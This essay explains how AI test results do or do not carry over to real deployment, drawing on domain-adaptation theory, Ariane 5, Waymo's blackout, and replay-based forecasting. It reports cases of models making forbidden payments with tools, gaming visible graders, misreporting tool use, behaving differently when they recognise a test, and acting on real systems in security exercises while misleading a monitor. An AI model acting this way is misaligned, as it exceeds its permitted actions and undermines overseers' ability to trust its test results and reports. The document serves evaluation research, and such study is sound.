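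Engineers routinely extend test results to untested conditions, often rightly. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10²² years. Engineers trust such a circuit because they know how it works, but that knowledge can have gaps. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip turned out to divide certain numbers wrongly, and the recall cost about $475 million. Intel then turned to *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification for every input. Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it requires a design that engineers fully understand and a specification as exact as the rules of arithmetic, and the airline has neither for its language model.

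### A bound with a term that nobody can measure in advance

Theorists have worked out what someone would need to know to carry a test result from one environment to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "refund" and "no refund". They define a *domain* as a distribution of inputs together with the right answer for each. The program learns in a source domain, here ordinary weeks, and then works in a target domain, here the storm. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, they prove that:

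error in the target ≤ error in the source + ½ × divergence + λ

The *divergence* reflects how easily a program can tell the two domains' inputs apart. To estimate it, the airline mixes equal numbers of requests from both domains and trains a second program, of a kind the theorem specifies, to guess where each request came from. If the best such program is wrong in a fraction e of cases, half the divergence is 1 − 2e, and this is the amount added to the bound. An error rate of 50%, which is no better than chance, adds nothing, and an error rate of 45% adds ten percentage points. The estimate doesn't require knowing the right answers to the requests.

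The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single program of the given kind could achieve. If the airline's program is wrong on 2% of ordinary requests, half the divergence is 10%, and λ is 1%, the program is wrong on at most 13% of storm requests.

But λ includes an error rate in the target domain, so estimating it requires correct answers from that domain. Suppose that half of all passengers cancel after the 24-hour limit, both in ordinary weeks and in the storm, and that the airline waives the limit during the storm. The text of the requests doesn't change, so the divergence is zero, but the correct answer for half of them changes from a travel credit to a refund. A program that decides one of these requests correctly in an ordinary week will decide it wrongly in the storm, and vice versa, so λ is at least 50%. The airline's program will get between 48% and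 52% of storm requests wrong, not the 2% someone would expect if they left out λ.

Ben-David and colleagues present their result as useful when λ is small. If λ is large, no program does well in both domains, so training in the source alone can't be expected to produce one that does well in the target. Even estimating the divergence requires a sample of requests from the storm, which the airline doesn't have in June.

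The allowance for sampling error is a further obstacle with large models because it grows with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that programs of the given kind can sort into two groups in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small by modern standards, and a million requests from each domain, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 68 percentage points. The theorem therefore gives no usable figure for a language model, but it is still a good guide to what a linking assumption has to cover, namely how the inputs differ and whether the right answers have changed.

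### Equal in the test, different under stress

Like the two agents whose behaviour differed only in a storm, real models can perform equally well on ordinary tests and differently on others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models several times with the same data and method, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number from which a training program derives its chance decisions. The models scored equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the training had not used. But they differed on *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that matters in practice but that held-out data doesn't measure. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Earlier writers had noted that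 one learning problem can have many nearly equal solutions, but this paper showed how widely this affects systems built for practical use.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between training and use. For example, one program for diagnosing skin lesions had learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, so any model that made the best use of those pictures would have relied on them and done worse on lesions no surgeon had yet marked. A developer can tell the two problems apart by training several copies with different seeds and running the same stress test on each. If all the copies get worse by about the same amount, the data are the likely cause.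 If only some get worse, the process is underspecified, and the developer has to use something other than the held-out score to choose among the copies.

Stress test results therefore apply only to the trained model tested. Whenever the supplier retrains that model, the airline has to repeat its tests with angry passengers, rare tickets and closed airports.

### From talking to acting

Many language models have gone from conversation to acting with tools, but their safety training has not always changed to match. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions that such training relies on. The first is that a model that behaves well on the training examples will also behave well inside a *scaffold*, the tools, memory and loop that make it an agent. The second is that it will behave well in real situations that the training did not contain.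 An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 counts against the first assumption. According to the 2026 paper's summary, standard training with human feedback made a badly behaved model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own products. Some of its Claude 4 models had behaved badly in staged scenarios where they acted as agents, and the company concluded that the main cause was a gap in their training data. The great majority of the examples meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless were ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. Those examples had been enough for models that people mostly talked to.

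Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared the same models with and without a payment tool. The rules forbade transferring more than $1,000 or trying to split a larger sum. Without the tool, the open model Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, the model attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed, and in 63% when the request contained no special pressure. When asked to move $2,000, it refused without the tool but sent $1,000 twice with it. The smaller Mistral 7B followed the rules on requests without special pressure but broke them in up to 76% of cases under other framings.

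Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. A chatbot without a payment tool also has an easier task, since it could not have made the transfer. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same kind of split in six models that were among the strongest at the start of the year. Each sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with its tools.

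Testers can close this gap by testing with tools, but differences they have not thought of will remain, and these may be small. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model behaved badly in tests with an obvious grader to satisfy and looked well behaved in tests without one. It would have passed a set of tests that happened to include no obvious grader.

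### Ariane 5's guidance unit

Sometimes testers could have sampled the new environment but did not. On June 4, 1996, about 30 seconds after its first lift-off, the European rocket Ariane 5 lost its guidance, swerved and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

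One part of the unit's software aligned it before launch and had no purpose in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on earlier Ariane rockets. It calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the 16 bits reserved for it could hold. The unit responded to the error by shutting down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

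The guidance unit had passed rigorous component tests, some harsher than the flight required. None used Ariane 5's flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed the fault if they had included the real units. The engineers had planned to include them, but in 1992 they decided to use software imitations instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified already.

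The engineers assumed that a unit that had worked on Ariane 4 would work on Ariane 5. They had looked for numbers that might grow too large, found seven and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed that physics limited them or that the margin was wide. The margin was adequate on Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's flight path, though the data existed. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would have made everyone more confident without removing the fault.

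### Waymo's cars in the dark

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced this precaution early in its service, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

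Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with California's utility regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and cars stood at intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which covers stops of two minutes or longer in which the car cannot continue without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

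The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and that cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but that is probably the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

Dark signals, remote confirmation and a large fleet were each familiar, but the combination on this scale was new. The trouble came suddenly because requests to the remote staff form a queue, which keeps growing once they arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait a few seconds. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented;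 Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.) Neither a test of a single car at a dark intersection nor a small power cut could reveal this. The cars also changed their own surroundings, because each one that stopped added to the traffic in which others were stuck.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, judged this a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). In the terms used here, the deployed system failed while the component did roughly what its designers intended. Waymo's record of few serious crashes did not help predict the failure, because it concerns a different kind of harm. The company has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify all cars that a district has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

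### When the first real use has to succeed

San Francisco's traffic recovered within a day or so, and Waymo could learn from the event. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI argue that developers may not get a second chance with more advanced systems. They expect AI systems that can outthink people, spread across the world's computers, invent new technologies and take power that nobody can take back. Developers can test such a system safely only where it has no real opportunity to do these things, so the first real test of its behavior comes when it first has that opportunity.

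The same researchers cite NASA's Parker Solar Probe as a machine that did work the first time. It flies through the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, which no laboratory can reproduce. Its engineers knew what each instrument had to measure and how accurately. They also knew what heat and radiation to expect, and they had physical models that predicted the performance of the whole from the properties of each part. They tested separately for vibration, vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. They compared many measurements from each test with the models' predictions, so that a surprise would expose a gap in their understanding even if the part had passed. One of the probe's sensors worked on its first exposure to the corona because a well-tested theory connected the laboratory results to conditions near the Sun.

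No comparable theory predicts what a trained model will do in a situation unlike its tests. *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?* (2022) adds that a system may be able to reach some environments only after it has become more capable, for instance by breaking encryption that had kept it out. Neither the system nor its developers can then inspect such an environment before deciding whether the improvement is safe. The essay compares this to parents predicting how their child will behave at university from how the child behaves at home.

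The argument is sound as far as it concerns tests, and it is an instance of step 4. It shows that passing safe tests would be weak evidence that an advanced system won't behave badly, but not that the system would behave badly. It also depends on two predictions, that some AI systems will be able to overpower human control and that people will give these systems the opportunity before understanding them. Most replies dispute that the jump from testing to use has to be so large.

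### Staying inside an envelope, and widening it slowly

An *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which someone claims a system works. For vehicles it is called the *operational design domain*, and it may specify roads, speeds and weather. The Ariane board thought that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its limits, and that such a statement for the guidance unit would have revealed the conflict with the new flight path. An envelope makes the problem smaller because the developer no longer claims that the system works outside it.

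Someone still has to notice when the system leaves the envelope, and the system needs a safe fallback when it does. A self-driving car can stop and request help when it can't determine what to do, but hundreds of cars stopping at once block ambulances. The airline could have its agent pass every request to the staff whenever an airport closes, but the staff have the least time then. Although both fallbacks work for a single case, they need a separate test with a thousand cases at once.

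The main objection to an envelope for advanced AI is that it rules out what people want from the system. A system that founds and runs a company is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, so nobody can list the situations it will meet. This objection is weaker if the envelope limits the system's actions instead of the situations it may encounter. An AI that does open-ended research could still lack the means to move money or copy itself to other computers. Such limits have to hold even if the system is good at finding ways around them, and a company has to keep them even when its competitors don't. Neither condition is hard to meet for a refund agent, and an envelope is probably the best available option there.

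Developers can also expand the range of operating conditions in small steps and check the results of each. This works well if problems grow gradually, because minor problems then appear before serious ones. Critics compare it with testing whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere by exploding a small one first, then one twice as large. If ignition happened only above some threshold, each harmless explosion would show little about whether the next would be safe. The power cut that affected Waymo had a threshold of this kind, and the smaller cuts had given no warning of it.

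The December failure still supports expanding in steps, because the city could recover from it. Small steps don't guarantee a warning, but they can limit the damage from an unexpected failure. Critics answer that even if AI improves gradually, there is still a large gap between a safe test and millions of fast, capable systems at work in the world. That is true if developers hand over control all at once. If they hand it over gradually and can take it back, they will have many attempts that they don't have to get right, but nobody will know beforehand which attempt will be the first that can't be undone.

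### Writing down what the system should do

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 and 2022 that AI safety researchers were wrong to reject the practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted them to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, listing the required behaviours and tolerated errors for each area of use. Ariane 5 supports Achiam's argument, since a specification that included the flight path would have led someone to test that path.

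Critics reply that engineers can specify a bridge or a sensor because they know what it should do in every situation that matters. In 1994, nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for building Amazon's later cloud computing business, because cloud computing did not yet exist. A specification could instead list things the system must not do, such as break the law. But a system that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system follows the spirit, the critics argue, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. In both cases, the main difficulty is getting the system to comply.

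Developers now use written specifications to train models, and recent experiments cast doubt on the claim that a specification's length and content make no difference. Anthropic trained a model first on material about its written specification and then on simple, one-turn conversations. The model afterwards behaved better in scenarios where, as a company's email agent, it discovered that it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent this, although the conversations had included nothing similar. *SIGMA* (2026) reports a similar gain from training on one-turn conversations about dilemmas. The most effective specification was a balanced one that explained its rules, which a one-line specification has no room to do.

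In *SIGMA*, the gain depended on what the training rewarded. When it rewarded only agreement with the specification, the model did more harm on one agentic test than before. Rewarding only a separate list of criteria helped on that test but not on another, and the two rewards together worked better than either alone. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about well-behaved AI affected the model's behaviour in situations close to those documents, but the effect weakened as the situations became less similar and disappeared on agentic tests.

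A good specification can therefore extend behaviour to some situations that the training left out. But in each experiment, researchers checked whether it had by testing the system in those situations, which they could not do in the cases the critics worry about.

### Rehearsing in simulated worlds

Experimenters can let disasters happen in a simulation as often as they like. One proposal is to raise AI agents in many simulated worlds, with no sign that anything exists outside, and to look for a training method that produces well-behaved agents in all of them. Developers would then use that method to train new agents in the real world, so none of the simulated agents would have to move from simulation to reality. Supporters note that general designs often work well across different tasks; for example, one type of neural network has learned language, images and board games.

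Expecting the method to transfer to the real system is itself a linking assumption. An agent raised in a world without computers cannot change its own program, so its good behaviour there is no evidence of what it would do if it could. Weak agents may lack tendencies that appear only in stronger ones. If the experimenters use strong agents instead, the simulation has to contain them on the first attempt. A strong agent might also recognise that it is in a simulation. Someone still has to carry out the method correctly on the real system, where a mistake may do as much harm as a bad method.

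More test environments help if they differ in the respects that matter, and the designers have to guess which those are. Ariane 5's engineers simulated many flights before the launch, including some with disturbed atmospheres and failed equipment, but never saw the fault. The investigators reproduced it by simulating the flight with the real guidance software and the real flight path, but by then they knew from the wreckage what to include.

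## How closely a test can imitate real use

*Fidelity* is how closely a test environment reproduces the real one in the respects that affect the system's behaviour. A simulation can include much realistic detail and still have low fidelity if it omits something that affects that behaviour. For example, Ariane 5's engineers simulated flights with disturbed atmospheres and broken equipment, but they used software imitations of the guidance units instead of the real ones.

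Different details matter for different components. Suppose the airline's testers fill a copy of the booking database with passengers called "Test Passenger 1" to "Test Passenger 300", and write each request in one tidy sentence. The refund rule doesn't depend on names or spelling, and these simplifications don't affect the payment tool. But they can affect the language model, because it reads all of the text. It may decide tidy requests better than muddled ones, and a name like "Test Passenger 212" is a strong hint that no real money is involved.

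Testers can change unrealistic names in a test once they notice them, but they won't notice every difference from real use. They can start with real requests and change as little as possible, rather than inventing requests and making them look real.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI does this with models it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

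1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, they fix the instructions for a judging model and count how often it finds that behaviour. This rate is the forecast.
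5. After the release, they apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or support for extremism, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. They did so after the model's release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

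The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests for harmful content with hard prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The replays and the hard prompts both covered 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The models failed none of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

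Forecasting the rate itself is harder, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

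In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change in 11, but their average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that the replays did better in 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is a weak defence, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed. The comparison with the hard prompts is fairer, since neither method has that disadvantage. A developer can therefore take a replay as good evidence that a behaviour is becoming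 more common, but a forecast of two cases in 100,000 is not much reassurance.

The method also cannot find very rare behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. For anything rarer, testers need deliberate attacks or forecasts from near misses.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

A replay can go wrong in two ways. Its conversations come from users of the older model, and people may ask a new model for different things. The simulated environment may also differ from the real service, for example in what a web search returns. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each behaviour:

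- **Forecast:** GPT-5.4 continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.
- **Same-model replay:** GPT-5.4 continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.4.
- **Real rate:** GPT-5.4's actual replies to its users.

The first two rates use the same model and environment, so any difference between them comes from the old conversations. The last two use the same model and conversations, so any difference comes from the environment. Suppose the three rates for some behaviour are 10, 30 and 15 per 100,000. The old conversations make the forecast three times too low and the environment makes it twice too high, so the total error is only a factor of 1.5. A forecast can therefore look good because two larger errors partly cancel, as they did in some of the real forecasts.

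The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

Developers can look for this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones, which they already know. If a replay of the airline's old agent produced 4 wrong payments per 1,000 and the ledger showed 12, the testers would know that the simulation was missing something before they used it to judge the new agent.

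Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. One run may include hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites involved may have changed since. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' replies, and used a second model as a judge to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first the judge picked the simulated run as the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulating model the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that day, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, where 50% would be guessing. They had tuned the simulation against this judge, so another judge might do better. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in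 simulated coding tasks as in real ones; the difference was just within the margin of error.

Outsiders have no access to a company's private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. An independent auditor can therefore learn something from public data, but much less than the developer can from private data.

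### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It makes a test misleading if the model suspects a test more often during tests than in real use and behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the runs it believes are tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.4%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the rate in real use will be 9.6%. If it suspected a test equally often in both settings, it would break the rule equally often in both, and the test would still be a fair guide.

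Researchers can measure how well models recognize tests by asking them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 746 test runs and real conversations and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical need. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

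The choice of conversations can bias this kind of measurement. Li and colleagues found that real conversations written by Claude models looked more real to every judge than those written by GPT or Gemini models, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A benchmark that took all its real conversations from Claude would therefore make recognition look easier than it is.

Replayed conversations can look much like real use to a model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify runs, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in those replays. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and Li and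 colleagues' result suggests that this could leave a recognisable trace.

Testers can also count how often a test is mentioned in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, usually by using a judging model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instructed its judging model to count only clear evidence that the model thought it was being assessed, not a mere description of the task. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo reported 41.1% when the model reasoned at length. According to Transformer, another news site, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

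A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. In every model, some of that activity distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance, though the two came from different collections, so the difference may partly reflect subject or style. At least 93.9% of the models' answers made little or no mention of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention it (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). Few mentions of being tested are therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

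### What recognition does to behaviour

The clearest effects appear when experimenters announce the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models' own values silently bias their answers. Most of the models tested showed much less bias when the prompt included a statement that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. These models therefore had not been behaving as if they were in such a test before they were told.

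A model's unprompted remarks are harder to interpret, because the requests that provoke them may also differ in other ways. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that such remarks had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

The effect can also depend on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that often made it mention a test. The model complied in 57% of cases when it wrote that the user was testing its ability, for example to follow instructions, but in only 25% when it wrote that the user was testing its restraint. Inserting one sentence of either kind into reasoning that had not mentioned a test shifted the compliance rate in the same direction, by 22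 points in the main comparison. (One passage of the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently through a mix-up of refusal and compliance.) Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

Experimenters have also tried to switch off a model's recognition of tests by changing its internal activity. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the 5,000 internal units whose activity changed most when a model wrote about being tested, and held them at their ordinary level. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test anyway, and the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop, so the result does not prove that the model had refused because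 it recognised a test. About half of the drop came from the units' direct contribution to refusal, which means that suppressing awareness in this way may partly suppress caution.

These experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but they don't give testers a correction to apply to scores. The size and even the direction of the effect vary with the model and the task, and most of the experiments that intervened inside a model used small open ones. Testers therefore have to measure the effect on their own test, for example by running it with and without telling the model that it is being tested. If the result changes, they should look for subtler hints that might have the same effect. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised this one without being told.

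### Models told that reality was a simulation

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models took part in security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they acted on real outside systems.

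In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents largely to the models' belief that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its investigators had since restarted the models from points in the original runs, with changed evidence. If belief in a simulation had caused the behaviour, evidence that the environment was real should have stopped it. When the evidence was clearer, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible real harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to read the same evidence as real when they saw it without the history of the task. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased in favour of carrying on.

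Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. The investigators tried several changes and recorded how often it continued to act on the target:

| Change to the evidence | Share of reruns in which it continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
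| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

Testers who had varied only how real the target looked would have found no effect and missed the condition that mattered.

These results undermine the practice of excusing bad behaviour in tests because the model believed that nothing was real. Excusing it means assuming that the stated belief is the true reason for the behaviour, and that the model will recognise a real situation. Neither assumption held for Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation when in doubt, because many of their training environments are simulations.

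In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The newer models are probably more cautious, since they also did better when Anthropic replayed most of the original decisions. But the simulation can't show how often any of them would act this way on a real system.

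A model's stated belief can mislead its monitor as well as the model itself. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads other models' runs, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The claim that everything was simulated was a common cause of both failures, making the model less cautious and the monitor less likely to flag its actions.

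Testers can set limits that apply whether or not the situation is real, so that the test doesn't depend on what the model believes. The exercises had not stated which systems the models were allowed to touch. At the airline, the $200 limit for human review could apply even to the test copy of the payment tool. An agent that broke this rule would then fail the run, even if it explained that the money wasn't real.

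### Testing in the real environment

The remaining way to make a test more realistic is to run it inside the real service. In *shadow running*, the new system receives the same live requests as the current one, but nobody acts on its output. In a *staged release*, the developer first lets the new system act for a small group of users or on a limited range of tasks, then widens its use if the results are good.

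The airline could run its new refund agent in shadow for a month, with the payment tool disconnected. If the agent disagreed with the old one on 300 of 10,000 requests, a clerk would need to read only those 300 to see which agent was right more often. The requests would be as muddled as in real use, and no passenger could lose money. But if both agents used the expired 48-hour page, they would agree on the wrong refund and the clerk would never see it.

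Shadow running also stops matching real use once the new system would have done something different. If it would have asked for the booking date, the passenger never sees the question and can't answer it. Testers can let the new system look things up, but they have to block or simulate any step that changes a booking, and every later step then depends on the simulation. Replayed conversations have the same weakness. The human reviewer doesn't read the shadow agent's summaries either, so the test doesn't show whether they would mislead him.

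A staged release includes all of these reactions, but the system's mistakes have real consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an early stage inside the company. After evaluations that could block its use, the model had a restricted deployment before it became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Monitors checked its tool use throughout and could alert people to stop it. The company used what it learned to shape the safeguards for the public release. Employees are realistic users of a coding agent, but they poorly represent the people who ask ChatGPT about their health or marriages.

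Comparing one stage with the previous month can mislead. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the service during that time. The airline should therefore run both agents in the same weeks and assign passengers to them at random, so that a storm or a holiday affects both groups equally.

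Small stages also miss rare failures. Suppose the old agent pays the wrong person in 10 of every 100,000 cases and the new one in 20. The airline would need about 235,000 cases with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance level. At 10,000 refunds a month, split equally between the agents, that would take almost four years. A first stage can catch frequent failures quickly, but it helps with rare ones mainly by limiting how many people they affect.

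It makes sense to run the new agent in shadow first, since this doesn't affect passengers, and then to start the staged release with refunds the airline can still reverse, such as those it holds overnight. Each stage tests the system only at that stage's scale. For example, a reviewer who keeps up with the payments from a tenth of the passengers may stop reading them when the agent serves everyone.

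## From test results to a claim that can be relied on

After the shadow run and the first small stages, a manager at the airline has to decide whether the new refund agent may serve every passenger in March. All the test results come from January and February. The manager needs a reason to think they will still apply in March, and someone else should be able to check that reason.

An assurance case is a written argument for why evidence from tests supports a claim about the system in use. When the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call it a *safety case*.

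### A small case for the refund agent

The airline might claim that in March the system will wrongly decide at most one in 200 refund requests for the airline's own tickets, excluding days when an airport is closed. Events could prove this claim false because it specifies a period, a kind of request and a maximum error rate.

Suppose a clerk has checked 1,500 of the complete system's decisions, on requests chosen at random from February's, and found two wrong. With two failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.3/n, which here is 0.42%. That is below the 0.5% limit, but it applies only to February. To draw a conclusion about March, the airline needs three sub-claims.

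| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system decided at most 0.5% of February's requests wrongly. | The clerk found two errors in 1,500 decisions. | The clerk looked up the rules in the agent's own library, where an expired page would mislead both. |
| March's requests resemble February's in everything that affects the decision. | The mix of tickets, languages and cancellation times has been stable for a year. | The airline starts selling tickets for loyalty points on March 10. |
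| The system used in March is the one tested in February. | The airline has fixed the versions of the model and tools, and clears the agent's notes after each case. | The search tool's supplier changes it without notice. |

If all three sub-claims are true, the main claim follows, because the same system will be deciding the same kind of request.

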